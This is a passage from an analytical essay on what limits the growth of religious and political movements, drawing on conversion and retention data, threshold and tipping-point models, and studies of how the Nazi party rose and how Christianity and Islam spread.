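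The balance is very different for old religions. The Pew Research Center estimated in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) that among adults under 55, about three people raised Christian had left the religion for each person who had joined it. The number of Christians still rose by about 120 million over the decade, because births more than made up for the losses. The number of Muslims rose by almost 350 million, mainly because Muslims are younger on average than other people and have more children. Few people converted to Islam or left it.

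Mormon growth now depends mostly on converts. In the 1970s, children born to members added 20.6 to 24.1 people per thousand members each year. In 2025 they added only about 5 per thousand, and converts made up 81% of additions.

Departures are harder to see. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) reported 17,509,781 members at the end of 2024. Converts and children added 477,325 people in 2025, but the total rose by only 377,431, so about 100,000 people came off the rolls. Deaths alone could account for that loss, which was 0.6% of the membership. People who drift away usually stay on the rolls. Stewart notes that the Church cannot find about 37% of its recorded members in Chile, and that it keeps the records of missing members until they would have turned 110.

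Surveys give a rough idea of how many members the Church has lost. Its records have put membership at about 2% of the American population for 20 years. In the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey, the share of adults who call themselves Latter-day Saints has fallen by nearly half over the same period, to 0.9% in 2025. Only 161 respondents chose that label, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between the survey and the Church's records. In Latin America, the Church's recorded membership grew by 2.8 million between 1999 and 2018, yet the number of congregations fell by 109. Stewart concludes that the many converts there did little more than replace losses.

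Jehovah's Witnesses count only people who are still preaching, which makes their losses easier to estimate. In 2019 they baptised 303,866 people, but the number of active members rose by 1.3%, or about 109,000. Nearly two-thirds of the baptisms therefore replaced people who had died or stopped preaching, though this is approximate because some active members are not yet baptised. The *2025 Grand Totals* list 304,643 baptisms and about 219,000 more active members than the *2024 Grand Totals*. Retention may have improved, but members can also be counted as active more easily now that they no longer have to report their hours.

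### A model of recruitment and departure

A simple model shows how recruitment and departures together limit a movement's size. Let *K* be the receptive population, meaning everyone who would join if a member approached them in the right way, including those who already have. Let *N* be the current membership. When almost everyone in the receptive population is still outside, each member brings in *c* new members a year. As the movement grows, more of the people its members meet already belong, and recruitment per member drops to *c*(1 − *N*/*K*). A share *d* of members leaves each year, and births and deaths cancel out. The yearly change in membership is then

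$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - dN$$

While *N* is small, membership grows at a rate of *c* − *d*. It stops growing when recruitment only just replaces departures, which happens at

$$N^* = K\left(1 - \frac{d}{c}\right)$$

Suppose that *c* is 6% a year and *d* is 3%. Membership first doubles after 23 years and eventually settles at half the receptive population. The other half would be willing to join, but by then people leave as fast as members can recruit others. The table shows the outcome for a movement that starts with 1,000 members and a receptive population of one million, and how that outcome changes with each of the three quantities.

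| Case | Early growth per year | First doubling | Final membership | Time to reach half of final membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 6%, *d* = 3%, *K* = 1 million | 3% | 23 years | 500,000 | 207 years |
| Recruitment tripled (*c* = 18%) | 15% | 4.6 years | 833,000 | 45 years |
| Departures halved (*d* = 1.5%) | 4.5% | 15 years | 750,000 | 147 years |
| Receptive population doubled (*K* = 2 million) | 3% | 23 years | 1,000,000 | 230 years |

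Tripling recruitment makes the movement grow five times as fast at first but increases its final membership by only two-thirds. Halving departures instead increases final membership by half. Even perfect recruitment could at most double the original total of 500,000, because only a million people are receptive.

This pattern holds for any values that let the movement grow, as long as *K* stays the same. If recruitment improves by some factor, the ratio of new to old final size equals the ratio of new to old early speed divided by that factor. Here early speed rises fivefold and recruitment threefold, so final size is multiplied by five-thirds. Better recruitment always raises a movement's early speed proportionally more than its final size.

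For a struggling movement, the gain in size can still be very large. If *c* is 3.3% and *d* is 3%, membership settles at only 9% of the receptive population, and raising *c* to 6% increases it more than fivefold. If *c* is below *d*, the movement dies out however many receptive people there are, so slightly better recruiting can determine whether it survives. Most new religions stay small, and for many of them *c* may be below *d*. Persuasive skill probably matters most for these movements, since one that already recruits much faster than it loses members has less to gain from it.

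The model overestimates a movement's ability to replace lost members, because it returns everyone who leaves to the receptive population. Many former members will never join again, and some warn others off. If nobody rejoined and no new generation grew up, the movement would use up its receptive population and then shrink. Faster recruitment would raise the peak but bring on the decline sooner. A religion that loses half its converts within a few years therefore has to find replacements for them and can't easily recruit the same people again.

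### Who counts as receptive

The model's main simplification is to treat recruitment (*c*) and the receptive population (*K*) as separate. A missionary who becomes better at answering doubts may convince people whom nobody could have convinced before, which would then increase both *K* and *c*. *K* has no fixed upper limit short of the whole population, so the more important question for a movement's final size is how far persuasion can increase *K*.

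Some movements won more converts by changing what they asked of people. In Roman cities, many Greeks admired Jewish monotheism and attended synagogues but would not undergo circumcision. As Alexander explains, Christian missionaries could offer them the God of Abraham without circumcision or most of the Jewish law. Doctrine can also make joining easier by letting converts keep their scripture. Stark observes that Mormonism usually grows faster in Christian societies than in others, and he thinks this is because a Christian who becomes a Mormon can add another scripture to the Bible, while one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to replace it. If a doctrine requires converts to be circumcised or give up the Bible, a better speaker might not be able to overcome that obstacle.

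Movements also raise *K* by recruiting in new places. Mormon membership tripled in the 1840s, from 16,865 to 51,839, despite the murder of the founder, Joseph Smith, a split over his successor and a long migration to Utah. All of that growth came from Britain. Excluding British members and emigrants, membership fell from 12,948 to 11,655. More recently, membership in Africa rose almost fivefold between 1999 and 2019, to 665,301, and the number of congregations rose more than fourfold, so most of the growth there seems to have been real.

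When a movement's growth slows, it is hard to tell whether it is running out of receptive people or getting worse at recruiting and keeping them. Stewart found that Mormon growth between 1997 and 2017 was slowest in countries with high incomes, good schooling and long lives, where there may have been fewer receptive people. But the Seventh-day Adventists, another Christian church founded in nineteenth-century America, baptised a record 1.27 million people in 2017, the year Mormon conversions fell to a thirty-year low. Either the Adventists were better at recruiting, or they appealed to people the Mormons could not reach.

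## Timing, thresholds and hidden discontent

A movement's receptive population can also grow within weeks, because many people will join only once enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. Its main example is a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person joins when the crowd is large enough that the benefits they see in joining outweigh the risk.

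### Two nearly identical crowds

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

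Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. A speaker who had urged both crowds to riot would seem a persuasive agitator in the first case and a crank in the second. Nobody could infer the speaker's skill or the crowd's anger from the outcome alone.

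The general rule is simple. Let *r* be the share of people rioting at a given moment and *F*(*r*) the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied the rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds are fairly similar, hardly anyone will go first, and at most about six people end up rioting. Once their standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly everyone riots. The average person is equally willing in both crowds.

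Friendships within a crowd can make a riot more or less likely to spread. Suppose people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. Someone with a threshold of 50% may then join when only 48 of 100 people have, if 15 of their 20 friends are among the 48. But when Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

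The extreme sensitivity to one person depends on everyone following their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act too early or hold back too long. Even rare errors removed most of the unpredictability. Errors could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. So in a whole country, one person's threshold probably matters little, and general willingness matters more than the story of the two crowds suggests. A willing population may still stay quiet for a long time and then move all at once.

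### What people hide

Under a repressive government, people's thresholds are also hidden. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that this is why some revolutions surprise even the revolutionaries. In his model, each person has a fixed private view of the government and chooses which side to support in public. The choice depends on how each side rewards its supporters, which it can do better when it has more of them, and on how much the person dislikes hiding their real view. The model leaves out the hope of changing the government as a motive, because one person's support makes almost no difference to the outcome.

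A simplified model shows how preference falsification can make a weak government look secure. Suppose everyone privately opposes the government, and their discomfort at hiding it ranges evenly from 0 to 9. A lone protester faces a punishment of 10, which shrinks in proportion to the share of the population protesting. Nobody protests, because even the most frustrated person finds the punishment worse than silence. If the punishment for a lone protester drops to 8, one person in nine finds silence worse and protests. With a ninth of the population protesting, the punishment falls to about 7.1, which raises the share protesting to about a fifth. The process continues until practically everyone has joined, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

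Kuran gives examples of revolutions that surprised intelligence analysts and even revolutionary leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, kept announcing in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. The tsar fell a few weeks later.

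The communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall within months of Kuran's article, and his model fits their collapse well. In May 1989, East German officials reported that almost 99% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. In the country's first free election, in March 1990, the ruling party's successor won about 16%. Fraud explains some of the gap, and some people surely changed their minds in those ten months, but much of the earlier support must have been pretence.

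The risk of protesting had certainly changed. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signalled that his troops would not rescue these governments, Poland's communists had lost a partly free election, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Later marches were several times larger, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. In a survey the following year, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

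The theory is hard to test because researchers can't reliably measure private views under a dictatorship, and a model in which revolutions are unpredictable is consistent with one at almost any date. Asking people afterwards is not much more reliable. Those who joined late often present themselves as long-standing opponents, according to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post that summarises Kuran's later work on 1989.

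Protesters in such a cascade may have come to despise the government long before, through years of shortages, surveillance and closed borders. If so, they kept their politics but changed their beliefs about how many others agreed with them and what the police would do. A speech, a rumour or the sight of a march can change such beliefs. This is a real form of persuasion and can reach enormous numbers of people, but it is much easier than turning a contented supporter into an opponent. The crowds of 1989 are therefore poor evidence that anyone could have talked the same number of satisfied citizens into a revolution.

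Some private opinions probably did change once the marches began, because people could now hear arguments that censors had kept from them. Kuran's model can't measure this, since it holds private opinions fixed. But it may help explain why new revolutionary governments often repress even people who fought for them, as their leaders remember how quickly support for the last government collapsed.

### A committed quarter

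Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a picture of a face. The partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then added confederates who kept pushing a different one.

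In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The confederates offered no arguments for their name. They succeeded because people met it so often that they began to earn more by using it than by using the old one. This makes the experiment a clean test of thresholds but a poor guide to politics, since the participants had no attachment to the old name beyond the money, no police force defended it, and nobody organised a campaign against the new one. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the minority needed is larger when people remember more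 of their past encounters, though it stays well below half. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10% to 40%.

Scale is also a problem. A quarter of East Germany's population would have been about four million people, and a movement with that many unwavering members has already done most of its persuading. The figure may be more relevant to online discussions. Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's use of undercover commenters, and a few people with many false accounts can look like a much larger minority.

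### Influential people and easily influenced ones

A movement might need far fewer committed members if some of them are exceptionally influential. Watts and Dodds (2007), two of the Music Lab researchers, examined this possibility with computer simulations in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*. In the basic version, each of 10,000 people influenced a few randomly chosen others, and people adopted an idea once a large enough share of those who influenced them had adopted it. Each simulation started with one adopter and counted how many people followed. Watts and Dodds called the 10% who influenced the most people "influentials".

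Large cascades required a mass of people whom a single contact could convert, with enough links among them to spread the idea across the population. At a threshold of 18%, the average in the main example, someone influenced by five people joins after one of them does, since one in five is 20%, but someone influenced by six needs two. Cascades stay small when people have too few contacts for the idea to spread, or so many that one convert is rarely enough to win over the next.

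Large cascades were possible only between these extremes, where almost anyone could start one. When the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, yet the cascades they started were barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, heat and the dryness of the wood rather than on the spark.

Influentials mattered more in a very unequal network, where the most influential person influenced 119 others, compared with 12 in a more equal one. When conditions barely allowed cascades, influentials in the unequal network started cascades more than ten times the average size. But cascades were generally less successful there than in the more equal network, because easily influenced people had less influence over others.

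These results do not settle how much leaders like Hitler or Khomeini mattered. Watts and Dodds simulated influence among acquaintances and deliberately excluded politicians and media figures. The influential people in their simulations reached more others but did not have better arguments. A persuader who made the idea more appealing to everyone would in effect lower everyone's threshold, which could let anybody start a cascade in a population where none was possible before.

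### The Nazi vote and the Depression

A crisis can also lower thresholds, and the Nazi party's election results followed Germany's crisis closely for a time. The vote shares below come from Adena and colleagues.

| Election | Nazi vote | What had happened since the previous election |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | The economy was near its peak, with 1.4 million unemployed in 1928 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | The Depression began, and the government announced its first austerity plan |
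| July 1932 | 37.3% | Major banks failed, austerity deepened, and unemployment reached 5.6 million |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | President Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | Hitler became chancellor, took over the radio and arrested Communist leaders |

National figures can't be used to separate the effect of the crisis from that of everything else that changed in those years. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, therefore compares 209 cities that were hit to different degrees by the collapse of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. A city counted as exposed if the bank had a branch there or if the bank's business customers held an above-average share of local company assets. Nearly half the cities were exposed. Before the crisis, the exposed cities did not differ systematically from the others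 in unemployment, income or religion, and the bank's presence did not predict the Nazi vote at any earlier election.

Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 points in the average city. It rose by up to 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in similar unexposed ones. Averaged over all 209 cities, the extra votes account for only about 1.3 of the 17.2 points. But the banking crisis closed banks nationwide, so unexposed cities suffered too, and the comparison misses any effect that all the cities shared. The study of Hitler's speeches had the same weakness.

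*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* is a similar study of the budget cuts and tax rises that Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, imposed by emergency decree. He set them nationally, so local voters did not choose them, but they hit some places much harder than others. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections, as well as neighbouring districts on either side of state borders. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. Deaths also rose more where health spending fell more, and those places turned more strongly to the Nazis.

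Poverty alone does not explain the pattern. Unemployment was very high in the United States too, without a comparable swing to extremists, and Germany's unemployed were more likely to vote for the Communists or Social Democrats. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues suggest that the Nazis did better among people who were slightly better off and had more to lose from tax rises and spending cuts.

Neither study explains the party's first breakthrough well. Its vote had multiplied sevenfold by September 1930, ten months before Danatbank failed and only two months after the first austerity plan. The downturn had begun by then, but unemployment was still far below its peak. Once the party had 18% of the vote, supporting it no longer looked like wasting a vote, which may have drawn in people with higher thresholds. Granovetter suggested applying his model to the spread of Nazi party membership, but historians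 have no direct measure of Germans' thresholds.

If the growth in Nazi support was a cascade, it could also reverse. The party's vote share fell by four percentage points in November 1932, although Hitler was still its speaker and unemployment was still severe. He became chancellor two months later through negotiations between Hindenburg and the former chancellor Franz von Papen. Adena and colleagues explain that these negotiations were meant to constrain the Nazis.

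### Finding an opening or making one

One could reply that openings help only people who can exploit them, and that skilled persuaders recognise, prepare for and sometimes create them. The Nazis exploited theirs. Immediately after the banks failed, Goebbels told party propagandists to present the crisis as proof that Weimar democracy was rotten. Twelve days after Brüning's last emergency decree, Hitler issued a pamphlet predicting that "this emergency decree will help my party to victory". The main rival party on the nationalist right had been less decisive. Its members of parliament had split over whether to support Brüning's first decree.

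The best evidence that propaganda added to the Nazis' gains from the crisis comes from comparing Danatbank with Dresdner Bank, which collapsed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage in the cities that depended on it. Doerr and colleagues found no comparable rise in the Nazi vote in those cities. Danatbank had a prominent Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, whom Nazi newspapers made the scapegoat for the whole crisis. In cities with a history of antisemitism, exposure to Danatbank added about 6 points to the party's gains. The gains thus seem to have depended on how people heard the crisis explained as well as on the economic damage.

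It is less clear how much of that difference was due to Nazi skill. Mainstream newspapers also concentrated on Danatbank and Goldschmidt, and the story worked best where people had hated Jews for generations. The propagandists connected the bank's failure to this old prejudice, but they had caused neither. A rival party with the same prejudices could perhaps have done so as well.

Hitler could also misjudge an opening. He tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923, when hyperinflation had destroyed Germans' savings, and went to prison. When the next crisis came, he was still in politics and had an organised party behind him. Persistence can make up for poor foresight. To borrow an example from Granovetter, if each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings have a 65% chance of producing at least one. An agitator who attends all ten doesn't need to predict which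 of them will become a riot.

Kuran describes revolutionary leaders as exceptionally good at detecting a government's weakness and helping to expose it. His examples suggest that even the most successful ones detect it poorly. In December 1978, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April, but he returned to Tehran in triumph on 1 February 1979. A persuader who knew what millions of Iranians privately thought would have had an advantage over both the Shah and Khomeini. Publishing that information might have been enough to start the cascade earlier, if people believed it.

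## Organisations, rulers and force

At the end of 1923 Hitler was in prison, and his party was illegal and falling apart. He ordered it to turn from a private army into a party that could win elections. He told a fundraiser that this meant having to "hold our noses and enter the Reichstag". At first, according to Selb and Munzert, fewer people came to party meetings while the speaking bans lasted, and the party did poorly in state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Mecklenburg-Schwerin. But branches kept meeting and members kept paying dues, so the party still existed when the Depression began.

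A better message mainly raises acceptance, while an organisation can improve every other step from exposure to lasting membership. By January 1933 the Nazi party had about 850,000 members and branches in more than 1,000 places. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) describes how branch leaders recruited members, collected their dues, assigned them work, and ran social and political events. A party correspondence school trained thousands of speakers, so a village could hear one without a visit from Hitler.

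### Is there always enough discontent?

Sociologists once explained movements mainly by the anger of the people in them. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, proposed starting with money, labour and organisation instead. They define a movement as a set of opinions in favour of some change. An organisation that wants to act on those opinions has to turn "adherents", who agree with it, into "constituents", who give it time or money.

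Getting people to work for a cause is hard because of a problem the economist Mancur Olson pointed out. If a campaign wins cleaner air or a new law, people who stayed at home benefit as much as people who worked for it, so each person is better off leaving the work to others. Organisations get round this by paying full-time staff, offering members something that outsiders can't have, and making it easy to take part. They can also raise money from people who agree with the cause but will gain nothing from it, as the American civil rights movement did from white liberals in the North.

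McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters if it is well organised and backed by some established elite. They added that organisers can sometimes create the grievance themselves. One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. A lobby set up by the trade union federation recruited pensioners only after the bill had reached Congress. The pensioners needed money for treatment, but this need had not led them to organise.

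If this assumption is right, a movement is rarely limited by how many people it can persuade, because plenty of people already agree but lack someone to organise them. However, McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial. It holds constant some things that a complete theory would have to explain, and they drew mostly on American organisations of the left.

One obvious objection to McCarthy and Zald's theory is that discontent varies a great deal. Kerbo, in *Movements of "Crisis" and Movements of "Affluence"*, tests the theory against the Russian Revolution. McCarthy and Zald credited the Bolsheviks' victory to their steady supply of resources, and Kerbo agrees that an organised conspiracy seized power in October 1917. But the tsar had already fallen in February, after bread riots in which the revolutionaries struggled to keep up with the crowds. Kerbo concludes that the theory works best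 for "movements of affluence", whose members have time and money to spare. In a "movement of crisis", set off by hunger, unemployment or war, organisation may explain who wins but not why people rose up.

Scholars of Latin America resisted the theory for similar reasons. According to *Resource Mobilization and Political Process Theories in Latin America* (Somma, 2023), many had suffered repression or knew the poor at first hand, and they found it hard to accept that suffering was secondary. Somma still thinks the theory is useful there, as long as resources include people and their ties to one another, which Bolivians with little money relied on to fight the "Water Wars".

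*Grievances, Mobilization, and Mass Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes* compares grievances with people's capacity to organise as explanations for which East German counties joined the uprising of June 1953. The capacity to organise was the main influence. Grievances also mattered, but only when they were unusually large and clearly the government's fault, as they were for independent farmers whom the state was pushing into collectives. Discontent also varies, then, although organisation may well be scarcer in ordinary times.

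### Choirs, rabbit breeders and the Nazi party

Satyanath and colleagues tested the idea that Germany's lively club life helped the Nazis by bringing more people into contact with them. This is nearly the opposite of an older theory, that demagogues do best among lonely, uprooted people. To find city directories from the 1920s, the researchers contacted all 547 towns in present-day Germany that had more than 10,000 inhabitants at the time, and some smaller ones. In the 229 towns where a directory survived, they counted 22,127 clubs, leaving out political and religious associations. Almost half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies.

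They measured club density as the number of clubs per 1,000 inhabitants. This ignores the size of the clubs, though towns with more sports clubs per head did tend to have more sports club members. To measure recruitment, they used a random sample of surviving Nazi membership cards, which included 9,169 people who joined in these towns between 1925 and January 1933. When the sample is scaled up to the whole party, about 35 people per 1,000 joined in towns with above-average club density, compared with 28 in the others, a difference of 27%.

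Some of that difference has other causes. Catholics and industrial workers were less likely to join the Nazis, and they also formed fewer clubs of this kind. After allowing for both, and for the size of the town, Satyanath and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in club density went with at least 15% faster recruitment. The estimated effect falls by about half if they compare only towns in the same federal state. A separate estimate implies that twice as many clubs would mean about 11% more recruits. (The paper gives 15.6%, but that approximation works only for small changes.)

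Chess, hiking and music clubs predicted Nazi recruitment about as well as veterans' clubs did, which suggests that the link wasn't just due to nationalistic towns having more clubs. Towns with more gymnasts and choral singers in the 1860s also still had more clubs in the 1920s, and the nationalism of those earlier clubs was mostly liberal. When Satyanath and colleagues used only the differences in club numbers that 1860s membership predicted, the estimated effect of clubs on recruitment was two to four times larger. They attribute this to better measurement, because the older data count people rather than clubs. It could also mean that towns with old clubs differed in some other way that favoured the Nazis.

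Individual cases show how clubs and personal ties could help the Nazi Party recruit. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and won over many of his fellow club members. Another recruit had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he greatly respected was one of their local leaders. Among isolated party members in towns without a branch, those with four or more club memberships were 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none.

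Nazi recruitment looks very different from that of the Unification Church, whose early converts mostly had nobody close enough to object. But the Nazi party didn't ask recruits to give up their friends, and a new Nazi in a middle-class choir around 1930 might have met little disapproval. Friendships then helped the party recruit more people rather than hindering it.

Dense social ties through clubs helped the party most while it was small, but they explain little of its final size. Between 1925 and 1928, membership grew by an average of about 34% a year, and by 18 percentage points more where club density was one standard deviation higher. Between 1929 and 1932, average growth was 63%, but the higher club density added less than 6 points. In 1928, the same difference in club density added 0.9 percentage points to the party's vote share, which averaged 3.4% in these towns. In 1933, it added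 1.4 points to an average of 40%.

Clubs did not help every extremist party. The Communists won fewer votes where there were many clubs, and the conservative nationalists did no better or worse there.

The effect also depended on how stable the state government was. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the states' stability by how long the same government and the same party had held office, and how much of the time pro-democratic parties had been in power. In the less stable states outside Prussia, an increase of one standard deviation in club density was associated with 0.44 standard deviations more recruitment. In the more stable ones, there was no link. In Prussia, which the same coalition governed from 1919 to 1932, the link was weak and could be due to chance.

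They suggest that people in well-run states had more reason to trust democracy. But the samples are small, with 58 towns in the unstable states and 48 in the stable ones, and the states may have differed in other ways. Prussia also banned marches and party uniforms and cracked down on the stormtroopers, the party's private army. A club member there may have been just as willing to listen to the party, but less willing to join an organisation that the police were targeting.

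### A third of the vote and then a dictatorship

Even at its peak in July 1932, the Nazi party was well short of a majority, and in November its vote fell to 33.1%. The party lacked money, and in December its head of organisation, Gregor Strasser, resigned. President Hindenburg had already refused to make Hitler chancellor. He gave in after negotiations with Franz von Papen, who wanted to return to government and believed that conservative ministers could control Hitler. On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis.

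The rest of Hitler's takeover took about six months, and he now had the police and the radio. After an arson attack on the parliament building in February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties, and the police arrested Communist leaders. Even so, the party won only 43.9% of the vote in the March election, so Hitler had still not persuaded a majority. He then needed two-thirds of parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without it. The deputies voted with stormtroopers in the building, and the Catholic Centre Party, whose voters had mostly resisted him, supported the act. By the summer, Hitler no longer needed to win a majority. As Adena and colleagues recount, the government had outlawed every other party, abolished the trade unions and closed all independent newspapers.

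Taking power also attracted followers. Nazi Party membership roughly tripled in the three months after Hitler's appointment as chancellor, and the party then stopped admitting people because it feared that too many opportunists were joining.

Still, Papen would not have bargained with Hitler if Hitler had had no supporters. Hitler's voters made him useful to conservatives who had few of their own, and his party's members made him dangerous. Satyanath and colleagues cite a war game in which the German army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men, concluded that the stormtroopers had a good chance of defeating it in a civil war. Years of persuasion had put Hitler in a position to be chosen, but the choice was Hindenburg's, and the people around the 85-year-old president needed to persuade only him.

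### What Constantine added

Christians had also become a significant minority before a ruler adopted their religion. From 303 the emperor Diocletian and his successors demolished churches, burned scriptures and executed Christians, but they failed to destroy a religion that had bishops in cities across the empire. The emperor Galerius called off the persecution in 311. Constantine converted the next year. He and his co-emperor legalised Christian worship, and he paid for large churches and excused the clergy from expensive civic duties. His successors slowly moved from favouring Christianity to enforcing it. Theodosius I banned pagan sacrifice in 391 and 392, and in 529 Justinian ordered the remaining pagans to accept baptism.

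The usual estimates don't show Christianity's growth rate rising after 312. Ehrman thinks there were about 30 million Christians by the year 400, half the population of the empire. To reach that total from 6 million in 312, their number had to grow by 20% a decade, compared with the 36% a decade that his figures imply for the two centuries before Constantine.

Some slowing is normal on an S-shaped curve, so a fairer measure is the ratio of Christians to everyone else, which rises by a constant percentage on such a curve. This ratio rose by 37% a decade between 100 and 312, then by 28% a decade between 312 and 400, from about 1:9 to 1:1.

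These numbers are guesses, so they can't prove that Constantine made no difference. The people who were still pagan in 312 may also have been harder to reach or more attached to their gods, so growth might have slowed much more without him. But if the guesses are roughly right, Christianity was already growing fast enough to become the majority religion without imperial favour speeding it up.

The emperors may have contributed more by keeping the spread of Christianity from reversing. Julian, who became sole emperor in 361, tried to revive paganism and died in battle less than two years later. From 381, Christians who returned to the old gods lost the right to make a will. In the model of recruitment and departure, a law like that would raise a religion's final size by reducing departures.

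Imperial force also had limits. From 317, Constantine tried to suppress the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa that rejected the bishop he recognised. He gave up after four years, and the Donatists lasted for centuries.

### Fast conquest and slow conversion

In Islam the rulers came first. Within about ten years of Muhammad's death in 632, Arab armies had taken Syria, Iraq and Egypt, and by 651 they had overthrown the Persian empire. Hardly any of the people they now ruled were Muslims.

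Richard Bulliet, in *Conversion to Islam in the medieval period* (1979), used people's names to estimate how long conversion took. Medieval Muslim scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of learned and prominent men, which often list a man's ancestors. Suppose an entry describes Muhammad, son of Ahmad, son of Rustam. Rustam is a Persian name and Ahmad a Muslim one, so Bulliet would infer that the family converted in Ahmad's time. He could estimate when by counting back from Muhammad's dates, allowing an average number of years for each generation. He did this for many families and plotted the running total of conversions, which formed an S-shaped curve like those for the spread of a new technology.

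For Iraq, his curve implies that 16% of the people who would eventually convert had done so by 791, about 150 years after the conquest. The share did not reach 84% until 976. These percentages exclude people who never converted.

Hanley (2018) points out in *Unlocking Islamic Names* that the method assumes converts marked their conversion by changing their names. Some converts may have kept their old names, and some people who took Arabic names may not have converted. Some of the samples are also small, such as the 154 genealogies from five dictionaries that Bulliet had for Muslim Spain.

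A more serious problem is that people in biographical dictionaries mostly came from urban families that had done well, often as religious scholars. Such families probably converted early. In 2005 Bulliet concluded that his dates for Iran reflected the cities and might be as much as a century too early for the country as a whole. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* argues that the dates for Iraq may need a similar correction, because the divide between town and village was just as sharp there.

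Historians have turned to other evidence, but it is patchy. Egypt's dry climate preserved papyri, including private documents, and Berkes surveys the names in those from the seventh to ninth centuries in *Onomastics as Indicators of Conversion to Islam in Egypt*. O'Sullivan (2006) describes an older view that Egypt's Christians converted in two waves, in the ninth and fourteenth centuries. The second wave came about 700 years after the conquest. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, scholars have paid little attention to the conversion of Iranians, who are now about 98% Muslim, at least in name.

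These problems make Bulliet's dates unreliable, but nearly all the known biases make conversion look earlier than it was, which strengthens the contrast with the speed of conquest. Force changed the government within a generation, while most of the population took at least several generations to change its religion.

Muslim rule still gave people reasons to convert. Non-Muslims paid a poll tax, and some rulers added humiliating restrictions. A convert became attached to an Arab tribe and might gain useful connections or a career in government. Islamic law also made leaving the religion punishable by death. But the early rulers did not always want converts. Some governors kept collecting the poll tax from new Muslims because they could not afford to lose the money.

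In India, the historian Richard Eaton points out, Muslims became most numerous in eastern Bengal and western Punjab, on the edges of Muslim power, and remained a much smaller share of the population in the upper Ganges plain at its centre. This is rough evidence that force and patronage were not the main causes of conversion, since either should have had the most effect where Muslim dynasties ruled longest. Eaton thinks people in the frontier regions already had only weak ties to Hindu society. If so, predisposition mattered more than proximity to power, though Muslim rule may still have been necessary for either to have an effect.

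### Presses and princes

The Reformation allows a better test of exposure, because by 1517 some cities had printing presses and others did not. Jared Rubin compared them in *Printing and Protestants* (2014). Cities that wanted new ideas might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so he used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had built his press, to isolate the effect of printing. Printers had spread outwards from Mainz, so closer cities were more likely to have a press by 1500, for reasons unrelated to Luther. Rubin estimated that having a press made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

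This is a very large effect, and printing must have greatly increased exposure to Luther's arguments. However, the method assumes that, after Rubin's controls for other differences between cities, distance from Mainz affected the Reformation only through printing. That assumption is uncertain because Mainz lies in the middle of the region where political authority was most divided. Venice and Paris were among the greatest printing centres in Europe but remained Catholic under governments that suppressed Protestants.

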